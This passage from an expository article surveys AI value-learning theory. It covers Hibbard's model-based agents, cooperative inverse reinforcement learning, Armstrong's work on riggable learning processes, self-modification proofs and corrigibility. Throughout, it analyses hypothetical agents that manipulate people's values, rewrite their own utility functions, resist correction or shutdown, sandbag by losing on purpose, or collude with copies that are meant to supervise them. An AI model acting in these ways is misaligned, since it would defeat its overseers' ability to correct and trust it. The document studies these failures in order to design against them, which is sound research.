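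A person's utility is $u(X)$, where $X$ stands for variables in the person's model. The AI's model has different variables, $Y$. The pointers problem is to find what in $Y$, if anything, corresponds to $X$. If the AI plans with the person's model, its predictions may be wrong, but if it plans with its own model, $u$ may be undefined because nothing in $Y$ may correspond to $X$.

De Blanc's translation always returns an answer, which is a drawback when the thing a person values doesn't exist. Suppose the person wants ghosts to be happy and believes that happy ghosts make less noise at night, but in the AI's model the noise comes from draughts. The translation matches states with happy ghosts to states with a quiet house, because the two look and behave alike, so the AI seals the windows to quiet the house. A better method would sometimes report that it had found no match. Someone would then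 have to decide what to do, perhaps by working out how the person would want to revise the value on learning that ghosts don't exist.

Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. They rank a world low if they notice mass graves in a news photograph, and the AI learns to prefer worlds in which killings stay out of the news. If the AI asks them to rank its actions instead, they have to foresee consequences they may have no concepts for. Their behaviour also reveals little about how much they value the happiness of strangers their choices will never affect.

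Wentworth does see reasons for hope in concepts such as "tree". Trees resemble each other, so you can learn about others by examining one, and learning the pattern helps any system make better predictions. If this holds for most of what people value, a learned model should contain something close to many human concepts. Large language models make this more plausible, since they learn from human writing and can usually apply words like "diamond" and "healthy" correctly to new cases. Designers who can describe a patient in English have a much better starting point than Hibbard's designers did in 2012.

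Agreement on ordinary cases does not guarantee agreement on strange ones, such as the sedated patient, and a powerful optimiser may seek out the strange cases because they score highest.

An agent can also share a person's concept without adopting it as a goal. Suppose developers train an AI to get a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI might know exactly what sort of generator the person has in mind. It could still supply a design with a dangerous side effect that the person won't notice until after pressing the button, because its training rewarded the press and not the generator.

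## Learning the utility function from people

An agent that can find a patient in its model still needs to know how to weigh the patient's health against comfort, independence and a longer life. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard cites a survey of psychology which concluded that people can't describe their own values accurately. He compares specifying values to machine translation, where programs that learn from large samples of real language do better than programs that follow linguists' rules.

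A value learner starts out uncertain which utility function is right and updates on evidence about it. Its designers still have to program what counts as evidence about values and how the agent should respond to it. Soares points out that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, which may not match what people intended.

### Dewey's pool of utility functions

Dewey gives the agent a pool $\mathcal{U}$ of possible utility functions and a rule $P(u \mid h)$ for how probable each one is after a history $h$. The agent then chooses

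$$\operatorname{argmax}_{a} \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid ha) \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} P(u \mid h')\,u(h')$$

For each complete history $h'$ that could follow the action, the formula averages the scores that the functions in the pool give $h'$, weighting each function by the probability it would have after $h'$. It then weights this average by the probability of $h'$.

The weights come from the end of the imagined history, when the agent has more evidence than it has now. A forum essay, *Value learners & wireheading*, explains why with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. Suppose a successful delivery is worth 1, the two places are equally likely, and phoning the customer to find out subtracts 0.1. Without calling, the drone expects 0.5. If it calls and scores the outcome with the weights it will have after the call, it expects 0.9. If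 it scored that outcome with its current equal weights, it would expect only 0.4, because neither destination is better than the other under those weights, so it would never call.

For any complete history, the inner sum is a single number. The essay concludes that trying to change utility functions according to the history "just gives you back a utility function". Dewey's agent therefore has one fixed utility function, which its designers determine when they choose the pool and the rule $P(u \mid h)$. If the right function is not in the pool, no evidence will lead the agent to it.

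The rule for judging which utility function in the pool is right matters as much as the pool itself. The essay proposes testing an agent by asking whether it would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that could rewrite human brains. Suppose the care agent's pool has two functions, one that gives 1 if the patient recovers and one that gives 1 if the agent leaves the patient alone. Treatment works with probability 0.8, while leaving the patient alone always succeeds. If the rule treats whatever the patient says last as conclusive, the agent does best by pressing the button to make the patient ask to be left alone, because it then gets 1 for certain instead of an expected 0.8 from treatment.

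A better rule would ignore anything the patient says after the button press, which is possible because the history records the agent's actions. But designers would still have to decide how much to discount a request that follows a leading question or a frightening description of the treatment. The essay suggests having the agent predict future evidence with a model that leaves out the agent's influence on that evidence. This model would be false, but the agent would have no reason to manipulate anyone.

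Approximations also cause problems. An agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead can predict that its later self will spend effort on more distant outcomes that it now ignores, and it may try to prevent this. The essay compares the agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after that. In two years, the hedonist will start worrying about repayment, so the best plan by today's standards includes a way to prevent the worry.

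### Hibbard's two-stage agent

Only a powerful system can learn people's values accurately, but such a system needs good values before it acts. LessWrong's *Value Learning* says the method is impractical below a high level of capability but, unlike most safety proposals, works better as AI becomes more capable. Hibbard tries to avoid the circular problem by having separate agents do the learning and the acting.

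The first agent only builds a model, by watching surrogates, which are simpler AI systems that talk with people. It learns from the surrogates' actions how the world responds to an agent. After a period that the designers choose, it reports its model and stops.

Hibbard proves that the first agent has no reason to misreport. The agent scores each program by how well it explains a history that is already complete, and no report can change that history. The agent also doesn't predict what people will do with the report. The proof covers only an agent that computes this formula exactly, not a trained system that approximates it and might do some planning along the way. The design also assumes that the surrogates, which talk to everyone, are safe, but no proof shows that they are.

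The second agent acts in the world and gets its utility function by questioning people inside the model. To rate a possible future, it runs the model forward, asks the modelled patient how good things are on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the answers. If the modelled patient answers 0.8 with probability 0.4, 0.6 with probability 0.4, and otherwise gives no answer in time, the rating is (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.7. Nobody has to understand how the model represents the patient's values, because the agent communicates with the modelled patient through words and images, as the surrogates did with the real person.

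### Judging the future by present values

In this first version, the patient's future self rates the future that shaped them. Hibbard saw that the agent could then score well by changing people, so he has today's patient rate the future instead. The agent connects two copies of the model, one at the present and one at the end of the possible future. The modelled patient of today explores a simulation of that future and gives it a number.

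Suppose the care agent has two plans:

| Plan | Rating by the patient's present values | Rating by the patient's values afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Give honest care | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Persuade the patient to want less | 0.2 | 0.95 |

An agent that scores the plans by the patient's later values chooses persuasion (0.95) over honest care (0.7). If it uses the patient's present values instead, it chooses honest care, because persuasion then scores only 0.2. Using present values therefore rules out persuasion. Making the utility function depend on the true state of the world does not, because the persuaded patient would really be more satisfied and no false observation is involved.

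For many people, the score of a future is

$$\frac{1}{|D_0|} \sum_{d \in D_0} f\big(u_d(h_0)(h_d(z'))\big)$$

Here $D_0$ is the list of people alive when the second agent starts, and $h_0$ is the history up to that moment. The model's states in a possible future are $z'$, and $h_d(z')$ is what person $d$ goes through in that future. The utility function $u_d(h_0)$ represents $d$'s values at $h_0$. As in Hibbard's other model-based utility functions, the agent then averages over the possible $z'$.

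The function $f$ is concave, so it rises more and more slowly, and the agent gains more by helping people whose ratings are low. One example is $f(x) = (3x - x^2)/2$. Suppose one plan gives two patients ratings of 1 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.5. The first plan has the higher plain average, 0.55 to 0.5. With $f$, the first plan scores about 0.57 and the second 0.625, so the agent chooses the plan with equal ratings.

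Hibbard's only way to compare one person's 0.5 with another's is to give everyone the same scale. The concave function makes differences in how people use that scale matter more. With the same $f$, moving someone from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.28 to the sum, while moving someone from 0.8 to 1 adds only 0.12. A person who rates everything low therefore gets more of the agent's help than an equally well-off person who rates everything high.

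The present-values rule also depends on what today's patient sees. Hibbard's simulation covers a short interval at the end of the possible future, and he acknowledges that people would be imagining that future without living in it. If the patient sees only a cheerful person in a small room, and not the earlier persuasion, the rating might be 0.75 instead of 0.2, and persuasion would then win under present values too.

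Fixing the list of people stops the agent from creating new people who are easy to please, but it also leaves out everyone born later. Similarly, if people's values are fixed, an agent built in 1800 would still be serving the values of 1800. Hibbard proposes redefining the utility function periodically, with new ratings and perhaps a new list, which the people on the old list would approve. His proof that an agent won't choose to rewrite its utility function doesn't cover these updates, because the agent doesn't choose them. Between updates, an agent that judges by current ratings may still prefer that people's values stay as they are.

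Hibbard does not prove that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, though he argues that almost everyone would give human extinction a rating near zero. He calls the design "intrusive and manipulative" because it requires a detailed model of every person. He thinks any superhuman AI is likely to be both, and that the most important question is whether its utility function serves everyone or only a few.

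Hibbard, in *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, uses the same first agent to check a utility function before anyone relies on it. A proposed agent acts inside the learned model, and its designers then explore the result much as meteorologists explore a simulated storm. The simulation shows what the agent would try to bring about, which is useful even if the real future would turn out differently. The agent's utility is 0 after a set date, and nobody looks until the simulation has passed that date, because otherwise the simulated agent might leave messages offering its viewers a bribe. Inspection would easily expose an agent that kills its patients, but it would be less reliable against one that persuades them, because the patients would seem contented.

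### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Hibbard's agent asks modelled people for ratings, but an agent can also learn from what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, a program watches an expert and infers the reward function that the expert is maximising. A survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), quotes their reason for not just copying the expert: a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a list of what to do in every situation. Developers have used reward functions inferred from expert demonstrations to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings.

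*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning to give a robot its values. First, a robot that watches someone's morning routine can come to want coffee itself, when it should only learn that the person wants coffee. Second, an expert who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because the demonstration doesn't show where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot overheats.

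They propose a game with two players, a human and a robot. A parameter $\theta$ (theta) describes what the human wants, and only the human knows it. Both players know the probability distribution from which $\theta$ was drawn, and both see the state of the world and each other's actions. At every step both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state, both actions and $\theta$. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, so it has a reason to learn $\theta$, and the human has a reason to teach $\theta$ to the robot.

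In one of their examples, a human makes two office supplies and a robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$. The robot can make 90 of either, or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that takes this as an expert demonstration infers a preference for paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that expects to be taught infers that the human cares about both and makes 50 of each. These are worth 50, and the gain of 3.2 over the 90 paperclips outweighs the 0.04 lost on the human's own two items.

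Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that at least one optimal pair of strategies for the human and robot depends only on the present state and the robot's current probabilities for $\theta$. The robot doesn't need to remember how it arrived at those probabilities, which makes the game far easier to solve than cooperative games in general. The result describes the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly, and a human who acts out of habit could mislead the robot. The designer specifies the possible values of $\theta$, their starting probabilities and the robot's assumptions about how people choose. Later work uses the same game to study whether a robot would let its human switch it off.

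Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, compares his design with the three principles in Russell's book *Human Compatible*:

- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. Hibbard's second agent maximises the combined ratings of modelled people.
- The machine is initially uncertain about these preferences. His first agent knows nothing about them until it has learned a model.
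- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. His model comes from watching people interact with the surrogates and with each other.

Hibbard also notes that Russell's design and his own both let people judge possible futures by exploring them, Russell's through films and his through interactive simulations. He considers it a weakness that his 2012 work ignored inverse reinforcement learning, and he calls the concave function "a hack".

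Hibbard's design matches Russell's on uncertainty less closely than Hibbard suggests. He says that his agent keeps some probability on every logically possible preference. The first agent does begin that way, but it reports only the most probable program, and the second agent acts on that program alone. If another program is almost as probable and implies that the patient dreads surgery, the second agent ignores it. Russell's machine would still be uncertain while it acts, so it would still have a reason to ask.

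Researchers have since made these games much larger. Earlier studies allowed at most about ten possible values of $\theta$, with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles about $10^{400}$ possible goals in a setting resembling the video game Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who both learn to play over many rounds. Its algorithms run efficiently and approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the reward of the best joint strategy in hindsight. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Both results make it more practical to find $\theta$ once designers have specified its possible values.

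### Agents that steer what they learn

In the cooperative game, $\theta$ never changes. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers agents whose values depend on what people tell them and that can predict what people will say. Such an agent might choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or ask leading questions.

In his example, borrowed from a comedy sketch, an agent is split 50–50 on whether baking cakes or killing people is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, the expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for three deaths and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for one cake, so it chooses to kill three people.

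| How the agent evaluates asking | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| By its present values, answer unknown | 1 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have, answer unknown | 2 | 1.5 |
| By the values it will have, answer certain to be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent makes the same mistake as the drone. In the second, it uses Dewey's formula and asks the question. In the third, it uses the same formula but already expects to hear "cake", so it avoids asking, because the answer would commit it to a goal that is harder to score on.

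Armstrong's remedy imitates a property of ordinary beliefs. A person who knows that tomorrow's evidence will make them confident of rain should be confident today. Likewise, if the agent knows what its values will be after asking, it should have them already. For every action $a$ and utility function $u$,

$$E[P(u) \text{ after } a] = P(u)$$

The probabilities may move a long way, but no action may shift them on average.

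An agent can satisfy this equation and still avoid asking about its values. Suppose it can make either three of the easy thing or one of the hard thing, and will find out whether cake or death is the easy one before it acts. If it never asks about values, it makes three of the easy thing, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will say that the hard thing is the right one, and it will make one of that, for a utility of 1. It therefore prefers not to ask, even though the equation holds, since cake and death each have probability 0.5 whether or not it asks. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as "cake is easy". He doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this condition in general and suspects it may be too strict. He also describes an alternative, an agent that is compensated for each change of values so that it neither seeks nor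 avoids one.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, separate two properties that a good learning process should have. In their example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent. A banker earns a reward of 10 and a doctor only 1, each by its own reward function. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function $R$ depends only on what the environment $\mu$ (mu) is like:

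$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the parents always agree, the child's actions can reveal which environment it is in but can't change which reward function goes with it. The process is *unriggable* if no policy changes the average reward function that the child expects to end up with. It is unriggable even if each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, although the choice of parent can then decide the career. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child picks its own reward by choosing which parent to ask.

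A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor, even though asking the father would have scored higher under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a single relabelling of its rewards can make any riggable process lead to this kind of loss.

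Unriggable processes never cause it, but an agent can still manipulate them. For example, a coin flip might decide whether a chess program plays white or black, with the program getting a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the flip, the program can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each function keeps its probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The program makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

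They also trained agents by trial and error on a small grid where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counted as correct. One agent learned its reward from whichever parent it asked first, and stayed at 50–50 if it asked neither. The other used the answer the mother would give if asked.

| What the agent knows about the parents | What the first agent does | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | Second agent's correct reward |
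|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a coin flip | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They always agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second agent illustrates a general repair, which is to define the reward function so that the agent's actions cannot affect it. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone will write down in an hour can write that function itself. It has no such influence if it is told to maximise the one that someone wrote an hour ago, or would have written in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues show that this method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

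Hibbard's present-values rule uses the values people held before the second agent started, so the agent can't change them. The agent could interfere with his periodic redefinition of the utility function, because each new definition has yet to be made. Whether it would do so depends on whether it plans with its current utility function or the redefined one.

With this repair, designers have to specify the imagined situation. On the grid, the mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose a default policy of walking to her. They add that designers would have to define "asking" and "parent" for the agent, and that a process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers have to settle most of the details in advance to make the process uninfluenceable, but the difficulty of doing so was a reason to have the agent learn values.

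### What behaviour leaves open

An agent with no influence over people could still misread them. The simplest ambiguity arises even if people choose nearly perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour in one environment identifies a reward function $r$ only up to a change of the form

$$r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma\,E[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

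Here $\Phi$ (phi) assigns an arbitrary number to each state, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount. Over a whole lifetime the extra terms cancel, except for one that depends on the starting state, which no action can affect. Both reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour. The difference can matter if an agent uses $r'$ in a new environment, because $\Phi$ fits the old one. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, watching people in sufficiently different environments can guarantee that the learned reward carries over, even if it remains partly ambiguous.

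Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify an ambiguity that remains even if the person is observed in more environments. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A patient who refuses an operation may dislike operations, or may want to live as long as possible but panic in hospitals. The observer can know exactly what the patient would do in every situation and still not know which explanation is right.

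The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations, as AIXI does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three useless explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they actually do, and plans perfectly.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they actually do, and always chooses the worst action.

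Any sensible explanation of a person's behavior has a reversed version that fits the same behavior, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and plans to get the opposite of what they want. Reversing both the wants and the planning adds only a few symbols to a program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposites. Without some assumption about how the person plans, whatever an AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

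These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could give the sensible explanation the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the useless ones, though they support this with evidence of how intricate human bias is. For instance, irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But the reversed-twin problem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

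A common model of human error shows how the ambiguity works. It says that people choose option A over option B with probability

$$\frac{e^{k\,u(A)}}{e^{k\,u(A)} + e^{k\,u(B)}}$$

where $k$ measures how reliably they choose what is better for them. Suppose patients choose surgery over drugs 73 per cent of the time. If $k$ is 1, surgery is better for them by 1 unit of utility. If $k$ is 2, it is better by half a unit. If $k$ is −1, because something in the hospital systematically misleads them, surgery is worse by 1 unit. The choices reveal only $k$ multiplied by the difference in utility.

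One reply is to measure $k$ where the utilities are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work that learns how people err from tasks with known rewards, such as a driving task in which everyone agrees that hitting obstacles is bad. If choosing A wins a game and 73 per cent of people choose it, researchers can solve for $k$ and use it elsewhere. This works to the extent that people err in the same way in both settings. A patient who plays games sensibly may still panic about surgery, and the observer could recognise this only by judging what counts as panic.

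Mistaken beliefs add to the difficulty. For example, a patient may refuse a drug because they wrongly believe it is poison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that AI agents' world models can't be fully inferred from their behaviour either, and the same is surely true of people. The paper works out the range of things an agent might do in new circumstances under every explanation that fits its past behaviour. An AI that serves people could similarly look for plans that do well under every explanation it can't rule out, but no such plan exists if the reversed twin is among those explanations.

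Armstrong and Mindermann don't think their result makes the problem hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Designers could try to give an AI the same assumptions. In this approach, the specification is a model of human error, and designers have to decide which of a person's choices count as mistakes.

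The theorem also applies to what people say and write, since speech is behaviour too, so an AI can't avoid this problem by asking people what they want or learning from their writing. Taking people's answers as true means assuming that they usually know what they want and say it honestly. This seems a good assumption in most cases, and Hibbard's second agent relies on it each time a modelled patient rates a future numerically. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

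## Whether the agent protects its utility function, and designs that let people change it

Designers who try to learn people's values will make mistakes, so they will want to correct the agent's utility function after the agent starts acting. The agent may also be able to change that function by editing its own program. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an agent will normally keep the goal it has, because a later self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. For the same reason, the agent would want to stop its designers from changing the goal.

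### Proofs that an agent keeps its goals

Hibbard turned part of this argument into a proof, in the 2012 paper that introduced model-based utility functions. At each step, his agent's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a'$ and also a policy $\pi'$ that takes over from the next step. The new policy may be the old one again, or it may be a program that pursues something else. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad v(\pi, ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao)$$

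The same $u$ appears at every step, so the agent uses its current utility function to score whatever its successor does. According to Hibbard's Proposition 4, this agent never hands over to a different policy. He proves this by contradiction. If a different policy were strictly better after some history, it would have to do strictly better than the original after at least one possible next observation. But the original policy, by definition, picks the best available pair of action and successor after every history, so no policy can do strictly better.

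The proof needs three assumptions. The discount rate must be constant, which rules out agents like the hedonist with the three-year horizon. The agent must change its policy only if the new one is strictly better. And nothing in the environment may read or alter the agent's program.

The result covers the utility function and the discount, but not the world model. An agent can't use its old model to forecast how much a more accurate one would help, so Hibbard's agent improves its model by looking back over its history.

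Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had reached the same conclusion about a machine that can rewrite all of its own software. The machine runs a problem solver alongside a program that searches for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change brings higher utility than leaving the code alone and searching further, which might turn up a better change. The machine can also replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one.

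This protects the machine's goal but not its abilities. Schmidhuber points out that some environments give the most reward for repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

Proof also has limits as a safeguard. Schmidhuber's machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) adds that an agent that approves only changes it can prove safe must reason about a successor that reasons in much the same way. If the agent's logic is too powerful, the logic becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent can't approve even obviously good ones.

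### Three ways to judge a changed self

Hibbard's agent keeps its goals partly because of how he wrote the value equation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three versions of that equation. Let $h'$ be the history one step later, $u_t$ and $\pi$ the agent's present utility function and policy, and $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ the ones that its action installs:

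$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & E[\,u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & E[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\,]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & E[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}(h')\,]
\end{aligned}$$

The hedonistic agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then. The ignorant agent uses its present function but plans as if its later choices will follow its present policy. The realistic agent also uses its present function but predicts how a modification would change its later choices.

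Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the care agent finds the same bug. With its discount factor of 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. If it keeps treating patients, it averages 0.8 per step, for a total of 8. If it enters the command, it no longer has any reason to treat anyone, and its average utility under the original function falls to 0.3.

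| Agent | Its estimate if it keeps its function | Its estimate if it enters the command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | May do either |
| Realistic | 8 | 3 | Keeps its function |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For the realistic agent, they show that any policy it changes into will act as well as the original on the histories that actually occur, judged by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Hibbard had shown only that one optimal policy does not modify itself. Unlike the 2016 theorem, his result relies on the rule that a change must bring a strict improvement. It holds even for ignorant agents, because they value every modification the same as no change, and the rule settles such ties in favour of no change.

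Omohundro's argument therefore applies to an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals. The agent must also know which of its actions would change it for the theorem to hold. The theorem doesn't cover tampering with observations, so the realistic chess program might still alter the board to show a win.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* that the guarantee also does not extend to agents that choose imperfectly. A made-up example suggests why. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 settles for any plan within 0.1 of the best. It could accept a modification that loses 0.8 of utility twenty steps later, because discounting shrinks that loss to just under 0.1. At the twentieth step, the agent loses the full 0.8, which is eight times the 0.1 it tolerates when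 choosing a plan.

### When the agent's program is part of the world

A hospital computer doesn't satisfy Hibbard's third assumption, because technicians can read its program, update it or unplug the machine. Ring and Orseau relaxed the assumption in two stages. First, in a companion to their paper on delusion, they let the environment read the agent's code. The agent then became mortal in one sense, because it could edit itself into a program that no longer pursued its utility. For example, an environment might give full reward forever to any agent that reduces itself to a single fixed action, and a reward maximiser would make that change.

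Ring and Orseau then let the environment write the code as well. An agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code may stop exploring. In their example, whenever the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks this likely enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it would never find out if the action later became harmless. Such an agent would also treat an operator who pauses it for routine maintenance as a danger to avoid. An agent with some other goal may also seek safety before pursuing that goal, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to do so.

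In this model a separate, infinitely fast computer still runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed that computer and let the environment itself do the agent's computing. The value of an agent whose successive states are $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

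Here $\gamma_t$ is the discount weight for step $t$. The agent never chooses an action in this equation, because the environment's computation determines everything the agent does after the first step. The designers make the only choice, which is the initial program $\pi_1$, up to some maximum length.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. The best initial square is one that learns to dodge or block approaching gliders. The utility function is part of the definition of value, and the best square need not contain any representation of it. "Protecting its utility function" has no clear meaning for such an agent, and designers who wanted to correct the agent might find no function in its program to edit.

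An agent inside the world also has limited computing power, and it can't work out in advance what it would decide with more. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, addresses this with his self-modelling agent, which learns from past scores to predict the score of its next action. Leaving out a rounding step, the score of a past step $i$, judged at the present step $t$, is

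$$ov_t(i) = \frac{\sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{j-i}\, u(h_j)}{1 - \gamma^{t-i+1}}$$

The denominator scales the finite sum up to the value of an infinite one. The agent looks only one action ahead, so it needn't assume anything about what it will later become. Hibbard compares this to predicting a chess program's rating from how many moves ahead it searches, which is possible before anyone builds the faster version.

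Hibbard offers three versions of the test meant to stop this agent from making people easier to please. For each later time, the test measures how much higher people rate the same events than they did before the agent acted. Suppose the changes at three successive times are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.05. The action fails the strictest version because some changes are positive, but it passes the versions based on the average and the trend. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the learned model would prevent all manipulation, and suggests estimating the probability instead.

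Even prediction becomes harder for an agent that treats itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare ordinary AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. They study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts its own actions and observations together, using one set of programs. In the simplest environment they consider, the reward at each step equals the agent's latest action, which is either 0 or 1. Yet for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this.

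The failure comes partly from programs that stop producing output, which leaves some probability unassigned. If the agent rescales its predictions to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment. The failure also requires a worst-case choice of actions, which the agent might never make itself. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI would behave badly in practice.

They prefer to fix the problem by enlarging the set of hypotheses until it includes agents like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on that idea and describes agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each would do better individually by betraying the other. Designers who plan to have one copy of an agent supervise another would need to consider this cooperation.

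### The demands of corrigibility

A realistic agent protects a mistaken utility function as firmly as a correct one. Suppose the care agent's function counts sedated patients as healthy. The agent expects a total utility of 8 under that function if nobody interferes and 5 if its designers fix the mistake, because it will then stop sedating people. It would give up any amount of utility below 3 to prevent the correction.

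Everitt and colleagues mention this problem and two others like it. An agent whose utility function changes as it learns about values may modify itself to stop learning. An agent built to explore by trying random actions may remove that behavior, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

The ignorant agent would accept correction, but it might also wreck its own circuits, because it doesn't foresee the effects of either. Designers want an agent that understands what correction does and still allows it.

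Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave this property its name. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it repairs safety measures that break or at least reports the damage, and it preserves people's ability to correct it even as it builds new systems. They then set a smaller problem, to write a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The function should meet five demands:

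- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It doesn't try to prevent a press.
- It doesn't try to cause one.
- Any agents it builds, and any later versions of itself, also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down isn't enough. If shutdown gives it less utility than normal work, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown gives it more, it has a reason to get someone to press the button, perhaps by frightening its operators.

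### Utility indifference

Armstrong had proposed a way to balance the two rewards. Let $U_N$ be the normal utility function and $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down. The agent gets $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S + \theta$ if someone does, where, for each action $a$,

$$\theta(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

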